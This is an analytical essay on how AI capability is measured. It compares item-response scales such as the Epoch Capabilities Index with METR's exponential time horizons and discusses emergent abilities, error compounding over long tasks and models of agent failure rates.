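The psychologist Joel Michell has long objected that psychometricians model abilities as quantities without showing that they are quantities. Classical IQ tests are an obvious case, since they rank people by total score and then assign numbers that make the ranks fit a bell curve. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal by definition, although the first covers 34% of the population and the second about 2%.

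Michell also noticed that the intervals in item response theory come entirely from inconsistent performance near each question's threshold. If every question had a strict threshold, so that anyone above it always succeeded and anyone below it always failed, the data would show that someone who passed ten questions was better than someone who passed nine, but not by how much. It seems suspicious that strict thresholds would destroy the intervals. Lewis suggests that a question with a strict threshold provides less information than one where the chance of success rises gradually with ability. But this reply works only if the inconsistency reflects ability, and not errors in the test.

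Defenders of the Rasch model think it can produce a scale with equal units. Benjamin Wright (1997), in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, agreed that a count of right answers is only ordinal, because questions, like apples, come in different sizes. He criticised Stevens for sorting existing numbers into types and seeming to let investigators decide which type they had. He argued that Rasch's method instead deliberately constructs an interval scale from observations that are not numerical.

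This claim is stronger than it may look, because equal intervals can follow from matching scores without any assumption about the link. Consider two benchmarks whose curves have the same shape and slope but different difficulties:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model F | 40% | 20% |
| Model G | 60% | 40% |
| Model H | 85% | 60% |

G does as well on the hard benchmark as F does on the easy one, so the step from F to G must equal the difference in difficulty. H does as well on the hard benchmark as G does on the easy one, so the step from G to H equals the same difference, and the two steps are equal whatever the shape of the curve. These scores would be inconsistent with the logistic link, which would make the second step 64% longer than the first on the easy benchmark. Luce and Tukey's result on two factors that jointly produce an outcome can yield intervals from order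 alone in this way.

Benchmark data are far from allowing this. The slopes differ, typical errors are about 10 percentage points, and the 1,324 scores cover only 19% of the possible pairings of models and benchmarks. Lewis notes that if someone built a set of benchmarks with equal slopes and kept only those that fit, the selection would guarantee the fit. The fit would then not support the scale, so the evidence would have to come from elsewhere.

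Even then, the choice between adding and multiplying would remain. Wright pointed out that exponentiating an interval scale puts it in ratio form, and saw no mathematical importance in the distinction. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the 1.05-unit step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 multiplies the odds of success by 2.9. A capability score that rises by a fixed amount each year therefore describes the same test results as a strength that grows exponentially.

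### The odds of answering and the ability behind them

Lewis's main objection would apply even to a perfect Rasch scale. Such a scale measures the log-odds of answering questions correctly, but the ability being tested could be any increasing function of those log-odds. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, their odds are 3 to 2 and 2 to 3. The first student's odds are 2.25 times the second's, but that does not make the first student 2.25 times as good at mathematics. Nor does winning 99.9% of programming contests against another AI model make a model a thousand times better at programming. In chess, the odds of winning come close to what we mean by being good at the game, whereas mathematics and programming have aims outside the test.

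Epoch AI calls the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) linear and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. It treats changes in the slope of the trend as signs of faster or slower progress, but adds that other things we care about need not be linear in ECI.

In one sense the claim of linearity is correct. If the formula holds, ten points multiply the odds on ARC-AGI by the same factor anywhere on the scale, which can be checked against scores. But the scale does not always match how impressed people are. Ho and colleagues put the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, although many people found the second less impressive. They suggest that people saw more intermediate models before GPT-5, and that data on early models are too sparse to trust. Lewis thinks the mismatch needs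 no explanation, because the formula largely determines the intervals and nothing guarantees that they match people's impressions.

Lewis argues convincingly against reading the size of a leap in ability directly from the index, but his argument doesn't show that all scales are equally bad. He accepts that capability is closer to linear in ECI than in, say, the 250th power of ECI. He also accepts that people can sometimes rank large gaps even when they can't measure them.

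### Units from outside the index

Benchmark scores can help interpret a capability index. In the data that accompany Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-4 has an ECI of about 126 and scored 92% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K but 1% on a mock version of the AIME contest. GPT-5, with an ECI of 150, scored 87% on the mock contest and 25% on FrontierMath, which has much harder problems. Models with similar ECIs can still score very differently on the same benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output both have an ECI of about 136, but they scored 22% and 51%, respectively, on the mock contest.

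Ho and colleagues instead suggest using the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as the unit, which puts o1-mini about half a unit above GPT-4. Anyone who has used both GPT-4 and GPT-5 has some feeling for the size of this unit, but the researchers concede that the feeling is vague and gives little idea of what a model two units above GPT-5 could do.

A measure that doesn't come from AI models would be a better anchor, and the most developed candidate is the time people need for a task. The capability scores of Ho and colleagues predicted METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. In their formula, a doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 0.19 units on their scale, or between 4 and 5 ECI points.

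*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) ties human time to tasks instead of models. Timing people is expensive, noisy and hard to do for many benchmarks, so *BRIDGE* first uses the two-parameter model to infer the difficulty of tasks from AI models' successes and failures. It then anchors that difficulty scale to the time humans need.

Anchoring a scale to the time people take on tasks can replace its arbitrary zero and unit with something people understand, such as tasks that take an hour. It can also test the scale's spacing. If difficulty inferred with a logistic link rises linearly with the logarithm of human time across many kinds of task, two quite different methods agree on which steps in difficulty are equal. That agreement would favour the logistic link over one that makes the relationship curved, but it would not show whether ability itself grows with the hours or with their logarithm.

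## Why does one capability measure rise in a straight line and another exponentially?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's 50% time horizon are two common measures of AI progress. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, came out in September 2024. Since then, the highest ECI has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. The time horizon, by contrast, has grown exponentially. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024.

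Three models with both scores show how the measures are related. The ECI scores in the table come from Epoch AI. GPT-4's horizon comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of METR's data. The other two horizons are the ones Gregory Lewis uses in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*.

| | Release | ECI | 50% time horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 |
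|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 4 minutes | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 293 minutes | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 719 minutes | 7.5 |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the ECI rose by 24 points while the horizon became 73 times as long. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the ECI rose by 5 points and the horizon became 2.5 times as long. If we count the horizon in doublings instead of minutes, each doubling corresponds to 3.8 ECI points in the first step and 3.9 in the second. The close match is partly luck, because both measures have wide margins of error. Still, at that ratio, a rise of 14 ECI points a year corresponds to the horizon doubling every 3.3 months, which is close to METR's figure of four months.

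The newest values are harder to compare. The highest score in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 is 162.5, for Claude Fable 5. At 3.84 points per doubling, that corresponds to a horizon of about 46 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. It added this notice in May 2026, along with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR returned to the problem in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

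### From stopwatch to horizon

The table is based on a version of the method that uses 228 tasks from three collections, covering software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has a program that checks whether a solution succeeds. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the two extremes in the original version: 66 single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, and research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

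METR pays skilled professionals to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours rather than two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically attempt each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't get usable times and used an expert's estimate.

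An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to its results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis:

log-odds of success = α − β·log₂ t

Here t is the human time, and α and β are constants for each model. The log-odds are zero, and the chance of success is 50%, where log₂ t equals α/β. That value of t is the time horizon, h. Since α = β·log₂ h, we can rewrite the formula as

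log-odds of success = β·(log₂ h − log₂ t)

This formula has the same form as the ECI's, with log₂ h in place of capability and log₂ t in place of difficulty. The main difference is that Epoch AI infers difficulty from the scores, while METR measures it by how long people take to do the task.

In this formula, a model's ability is the logarithm of its time horizon. The table shows what happens when ability rises one unit at a time, with β set to 0.6 as an example.

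| Ability gained | Horizon | Success on 15-minute tasks | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 4-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 77% | 50% | 23% |
| 1 | 2 hours | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 92% | 77% | 50% |
| 3 | 8 hours | 95% | 86% | 65% |

From each row to the next, the log-odds in every column rise by 0.6 and the horizon doubles. If a developer's models gain one unit of ability every four months, a chart of their ability over time is a straight line, while a chart of their horizon in hours is an exponential curve. Both charts describe the same test results.

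The rows are this regular because β stays the same. METR's original method gives each model its own β, but Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared value did better on 11 of 12 measures of how well the curve predicts results that weren't used to fit it.

### Six per cent per doubling

Lewis shows the same thing without curve fitting by replacing each model's horizon with its raw score, the share of METR's tasks it completes. His chart of raw scores on a linear axis closely resembles METR's chart of horizons on a logarithmic axis. Both show a roughly straight line until about 2024 and a steeper one afterward. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a gain of about six percentage points in raw score. We should expect a close match, much as in the Rasch model, because every model attempts the same tasks.

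The spacing of the tasks explains the six-point gain per doubling. METR's original tasks ranged from 1 second to 16 hours, or 15.8 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling would contain 6.3% of them, and a model whose horizon doubled would score about six points higher.

The score depends on how many tasks of each length METR included. If METR had included many more tasks between one and four hours long, scores would have risen sharply as models passed through that range. The horizon would have stayed about the same, provided the logistic curve fits, because it depends on the task lengths at which models succeed. So the horizon is more than an exponential function of the score, because it also includes the measured human times.

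### Why human times multiply

Lewis offers a general reason why hours grow exponentially when scores rise steadily, and it concerns people rather than AI. He suggests that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. With 2 as the base,

time = k·2^(difficulty − ability)

where k is a constant. Suppose five tasks increase in difficulty by one unit at a time, and the easiest takes a certain programmer 15 minutes. The others then take 30 minutes, one hour, two hours and four hours. An AI model that improves by one unit a year moves up by one task a year, so its horizon doubles every year although its ability rises in a straight line.

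A programmer who is one unit better needs half as long for each task, across tasks that range from 7.5 minutes to two hours. If METR had timed that programmer, every horizon would have been half as long, but the doubling time would have been the same. On this account, a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for people with a certain level of skill.

Lewis draws on research into how long people take to respond, from simple reaction times to untimed online tests. These times are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and psychologists often model them with a formula like the one above. In METR's data, too, different people's times on the same task differ by multiples. On tasks taken from maintaining METR's code, its own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired. Lewis thinks few would conclude from such a gap that one person is ten times as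 able as another.

This is good evidence that differences in speed multiply, but weaker evidence that the logarithm of time is the true scale of ability. Incomes are also roughly lognormal over much of their range, and that does not make the logarithm of income the true measure of what people earn.

Nguyen and Fithian tested part of this explanation directly. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models completed it, and allowed difficulty to rise unevenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Over most of the range the relation was close to a straight line, so human times and AI results give broadly the same spacing between tasks. But between about 2 and 30 minutes the line was nearly flat. A model therefore has to improve much less to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes a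 doubling of the horizon a reasonable unit of ability only outside the flat stretch, and GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes falls inside it.

### Is Opus 4.6 more than twice as capable as Opus 4.5?

Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this one update to an existing model would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis uses this to argue that capability can't be proportional to the time horizon.

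Lewis admits that the example may be unfair. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, its margin of error is very wide, and with horizons at 80% reliability its gain is only 40% as large as all earlier gains combined. But he also points to the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, which exceeds all earlier gains combined at both levels of reliability. Measured by horizon, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 30 times as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, whereas on Ho and colleagues' capability scale it is less than twice as large. Any quantity that doubles regularly behaves like this, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined.

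Common caveats about time horizons don't remove the problem. If every horizon were only a tenth as long on messy real work, Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of 29 minutes and Opus 4.6 would have one of 72 minutes. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would still be larger than the step from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. The result looks more ordinary on a logarithmic scale, where the later step is 21% as large as the earlier one, whether we measure it in doublings or in ECI points.

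The argument counts against using hours to measure a model's capability, but not against using them to measure task length. The latest doubling of the number of transistors on a chip also added more transistors than all the earlier doublings together, and engineers don't find that absurd because they are only counting transistors. Likewise, we can say that Opus 4.6 completes tasks 2.5 times as long as those Opus 4.5 completes without claiming that it is 2.5 times as good.

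### What hours have in their favour

Unlike ECI points, hours form a ratio scale, and their unit exists outside AI testing. Most people can picture a task that takes a professional 12 hours, but an ECI of 155 means little without a list of the benchmarks that a model with that score can pass. Work also has a price per hour, so task length has an obvious, if loose, connection to economic value.

The method does not guarantee the exponential trend either. METR times people without reference to AI, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that the models' release dates play no part in the fit, so the growth is "entirely empirical". If models had gained a fixed number of minutes each year, the line on METR's logarithmic chart would have flattened. METR compared several curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which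 would rise to infinity at a certain date. METR rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing.

METR has also found similar exponential trends outside its own tasks, in domains including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Lewis agrees that the good fit between human time and AI success is a finding and not a definition. He claims that it combines a fact about AI, that models improve steadily in units of difficulty, with a fact about tasks and people, that each unit of difficulty multiplies the time people need. The exponential curve is the right one for someone who cares about the length of tasks that AI can take over, because that length depends on both facts.

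METR explains that the hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. The people METR times start without background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, not someone who knows the code.

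For similar reasons, METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs. Most jobs involve other people and have no program that scores the result, and agents do worse on messier tasks. Agents also do much worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. In the November update, according to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

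Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR's tasks are so contrived, and the people it timed so few and unrepresentative, that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. If real work is harder for AI than METR's tasks by a constant factor, the horizons are too long but the doubling time is right. If the gap widens over time, the doubling time is wrong too. Naam reports signs of a widening gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% reliability, the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

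### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI found that the highest ECI rose by about 8 points per year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its task suite in 2026, reports a bigger change, from about threefold annual growth before 2024 to about tenfold afterwards.

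Epoch AI's later analysis groups models by type instead of by date. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year, and other models gained 6. The line for reasoning models starts at 137.3 in mid-September 2024, when the other line is at about 132.6. That jump equals nine months' progress at the slower rate. The ratio of two slopes is the same on every smooth scale only where the trend has no jump, so "more than twice as fast" applies to ECI points and might not hold on another scale.

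Lewis suggests that changes in the tests could have produced the break. Around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers published many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the areas where these models are strongest. An index that gives each model a single score has to combine all its benchmarks into one measure of improvement, and the new benchmarks may have shifted that measure towards what the newest models do best. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. The ECI's formula should correct for sharper tests, but only if all benchmarks have curves of the same shape and measure the same general ability.

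He finds a similar divide in METR's tasks. About a quarter of them are very short, and most of the rest come from a separate collection of longer software tasks. Models' scores began to rise faster once they passed about 25%, which is where the short tasks run out. Long tasks should separate models more sharply than short ones. Suppose one model gets each small step right 95% of the time and another 98%. They differ by 3 percentage points on a single step, but on a task with 20 such steps in a row, the first succeeds 36% of the time and the second 67%. So if models improve at a constant rate, their scores will rise slowly across the short tasks and quickly across the long ones, and fitting one curve to both will make progress appear to speed up.

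The mismatch between short and long tasks has at least one odd effect on the published numbers. If we edit the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on all the short tasks it failed, its horizon falls by about a quarter, because the extra successes make the fitted curve steeper and it drops to 50% at a shorter task length. The horizon estimate is therefore sensitive to how the two collections of tasks fit together.

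Lewis calls his case far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may be sharper, with the formula correcting for it as intended. Older benchmarks may also look less sharp than they are, because most of their scores come from recent models that are close to the maximum. A fourth measure, the WeirdML benchmark, also leaves the question open. Epoch AI saw no speed-up on it, which Lewis counts in his favour because WeirdML is a single, less sharp benchmark with no seam. Epoch AI notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably, and that developers haven't focused their recent training on this kind of test.

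Several kinds of evidence could separate a real speed-up from an effect of the tests. One approach is to fit METR's longer tasks alone, for models from before and after 2024. The trend on those tasks should be straight if the seam caused the break, but should still bend if progress really sped up. The original paper already found a steeper trend on the longer tasks alone, as Lewis's account predicts, but that doesn't show the trend is straight. Early models also completed so few of these tasks that their horizons are very uncertain. Fitting separate curves to the short and long tasks would test the same idea and keep all the data.

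The equivalent check for the ECI is to score old and new models on one fixed set of benchmarks. Lewis didn't try this, because removing benchmarks from such sparse data could hide a real break as easily as a false one. New tests of the older models would help more than reanalyzing the existing scores, if the tests are easy enough for those models to get some answers right.

Tests in other subjects would show how general any speed-up is. The three measures that sped up are the ECI, METR's horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks, and Epoch AI says they concentrate on programming and mathematics. A program can check answers in both subjects, so they suit reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Progress in these subjects may have sped up while the tests came to focus more on them, so that the indices recorded a gain in particular skills as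 a gain in general capability. Both happening together seems more likely than either alone.

The same problem affects a more recent claim. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The measure is Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes models the company hasn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays two of METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may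 have been unusually slow. Because the result is a ratio, if the normal pace was 25% faster than the one METR used for comparison, the speed-up falls from 1.9 times to about 1.5.

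## What do capability scales hide near their top and bottom?

Near the bottom of a scale, the most common problem is all-or-nothing scoring. For example, the sum of two four-digit numbers can have five digits, and a test usually gives credit only if all five are right. If a task has L steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability p^L.

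| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of digits right | Sums completely right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.001% |
| 30% | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 3.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 59% |

Each row adds one correct digit on average. The share of correct sums rises by 3 percentage points over the first two steps and by 42 over the last one. On a test of 100 sums, the models in the first two rows would usually both score zero, so the test wouldn't show the difference between them.

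### The debate over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed flat and then jumped. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots scores against training compute on a logarithmic axis. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then did much better at 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models improved in the same way at 10²³ FLOP. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that its design or training method was the cause. But Google's PaLM, trained with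 about eight times as much compute, later beat guessing without the changes they had suggested.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps mostly come from the way researchers score the answers. They assumed that loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N. The chance of getting one token right is then e^(−(c/N)^a), where c and a are positive constants, and the chance of getting L tokens right is

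accuracy = e^(−L·(c/N)^a)

When L is large, this curve stays near zero and then climbs steeply, although the loss improves smoothly throughout. Krajewski and colleagues later fitted a formula of the same shape to benchmark scores, using compute instead of parameters.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. As model size increased, performance jumped when the team counted only exact answers, but the same outputs improved smoothly when it counted how many tokens had to change to correct each answer. Using many more test questions, the team also found that even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance.

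Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at claims about BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. Of the 39 metrics its designers preferred, only four showed the claimed jumps, and two of those accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One of the two is exact matching. The other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option, and none otherwise. Suppose a question has two options, and a model's probability for the right one rises from 40% to 49% and then to 51%. Its score on this second metric stays at 0 and then jumps to 1. Its Brier score, which here is the squared gap between that probability and 1, improves from 0.36 to 0.26 to 0.24. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

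Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved among small models whose scores stayed flat. But they called it incomplete for two reasons. First, all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain why the quality of a model's intermediate steps would suddenly rise above chance. Second, jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get exactly right. The Brier scores answer the second objection, at least for LaMDA, but the arithmetic experiments don't test the first.

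The critique is convincing about many of the published jumps, but it doesn't rule out real ones. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors in different tokens aren't independent. Their largest model also had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so a smooth line between them is partly an assumption. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. In some experiments, for example, models that differ only in their random seed split into two groups, one that learns the task and one that doesn't, and a continuous metric wouldn't remove that split.

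Counting only exact answers makes sense for someone who needs correct sums, since a sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong. A smooth metric, such as accuracy per digit, is better for forecasting because it measures progress among models that all score zero on exact answers. Both metrics can describe the same models correctly, since accuracy per digit can rise steadily while the share of exact answers rises suddenly.

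### Each extra nine

Percentages compress progress near the top in a similar way. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but cuts errors from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. The table compares this step with others, using natural logarithms for the log-odds.

| Rise in accuracy | Percentage points | Errors divided by | Fall in log₁₀ of error rate | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
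| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9 | 1.01 | 0.004 | 2.3 |
| 1% to 10% | 9 | 1.1 | 0.04 | 2.4 |
| 50% to 90% | 40 | 5 | 0.70 | 2.2 |
| 90% to 99% | 9 | 10 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 2.3 |

The step from 50% to 90% is by far the largest of the five in percentage points, but all five are nearly equal in log-odds. The logarithm of the error rate closely matches log-odds near the top but barely changes with progress near the bottom.

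Which column to use depends on the task. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which is useless until it has eliminated nearly all its errors, with a system for making scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero could be transformative. The error rate is the natural measure for the autopilot. For the scientific system, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 1% means ten times as many breakthroughs, but the error rate falls only from 99.9% to 99%.

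### From steps to long tasks

The same arithmetic that produces sudden jumps at the bottom produces very long tasks at the top. If p^H = 0.5, the number of steps that a model completes half the time is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

Suppose a model has the same chance of getting each step of a task right, and errors are independent. Let H be the number of steps at which it has a 50% chance of finishing without an error. H is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. When errors are rare, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles H.

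*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. For H to keep doubling from 1 step to 32, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and then 98%. Scores on a benchmark of single steps would level off while the length of tasks a model could complete grew exponentially.

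To measure performance on long tasks directly, researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest of the seven main models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, had less than an even chance of keeping the total correct through 15 turns. If its accuracy had been the same on every turn, it would have been at most about 95.5%, well below its actual accuracy on the first turn.

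So accuracy fell during the task. To find out why, the team rewrote the history of earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a correct history, models of over 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect. The more errors the history contained, the worse they did. The team attributes this to language models learning to continue whatever text they are given, including text full of mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

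The team also measured the longest list of numbers that reasoning models could add in a single turn and get right at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 numbers for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, these results would imply accuracies per step of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but their accuracies per step would differ by only 0.18 percentage points.

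The formula for H errs in the opposite direction, giving too low a value, when a model can correct its mistakes. If a model with 99% accuracy per step finds and repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective accuracy is 99.9% and H rises from 69 to 693. Sinha and colleagues didn't give credit for such repairs. They consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, because real tasks offer many possible actions and more than one correct plan.

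A larger experiment gives the formula some support. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs by AI agents on tasks of varying length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the success rate fell by a constant factor with each added step, as p^L predicts. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some critical length and then failed. The paper compared only three shapes (a constant factor, a threshold and a straight line), so a slowly changing failure rate could still have looked constant.

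### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The formula gives an AI agent a half-life, equal to its 50% time horizon, when applied to human time instead of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would then complete two-hour tasks a quarter of the time and three-hour tasks an eighth of the time.

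The model has only one free parameter, so METR's data can test it. An agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered the difference from 0.32 within the margin of error. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the ratios were 0.17 to 0.25, all below the prediction.

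Claude Opus 4.5 was much further from a constant failure rate. On METR's older task suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, and it would have failed 6% of 27-minute tasks instead of 20%.

Hamilton (2026) tried a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

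Here t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for humans. Ord withdrew the constant rate because of these estimates in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

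If k were 0.6, which Ord took as typical for AI agents, the 80% horizon would be 0.15 times the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's ratio would require a k of about 0.48, which is closer to the human value. Ord had expected Hamilton's estimate for this model to be closer to the human value than those for other models, and was puzzled when it was similar to them. He suspected noise in the data.

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with the logistic curve METR fits to the logarithm of human time. Each fit better for seven models. The next table shows three curves extended to higher reliability for Opus 4.5. All three pass through its 50% horizon, and the last two also pass through its 80% horizon.

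| Success required | Constant failure rate | METR's type of curve | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The curves also differ on long tasks. For a 24-hour task, the constant rate predicts 3% success, METR's type of curve predicts 28%, and the Weibull predicts 22%.

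When Hamilton fitted both flexible curves to all the data, they diverged more than they do here. According to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the other curve's. METR's original paper did not give horizons even at 95% reliability, because there was too little data. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing between failure rates of around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Someone buying an autopilot, which must rarely fail, would therefore learn little from a 50% horizon.

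### A falling rate or a mixture of tasks?

A curve with k below 1 can result from a mix of easy and hard tasks, even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Ord pointed out in a footnote to his original paper that tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the others. Its failure rate is constant on each task, but over the whole set its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon is 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. This happens because the hard tasks account for most of the early failures, while most of the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones.

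Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that some mixture of constant failure rates exactly reproduces METR's type of curve whenever the ratio of the two horizons is a quarter or less. Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 is therefore compatible with each task having its own half-life, but not with all tasks sharing one.

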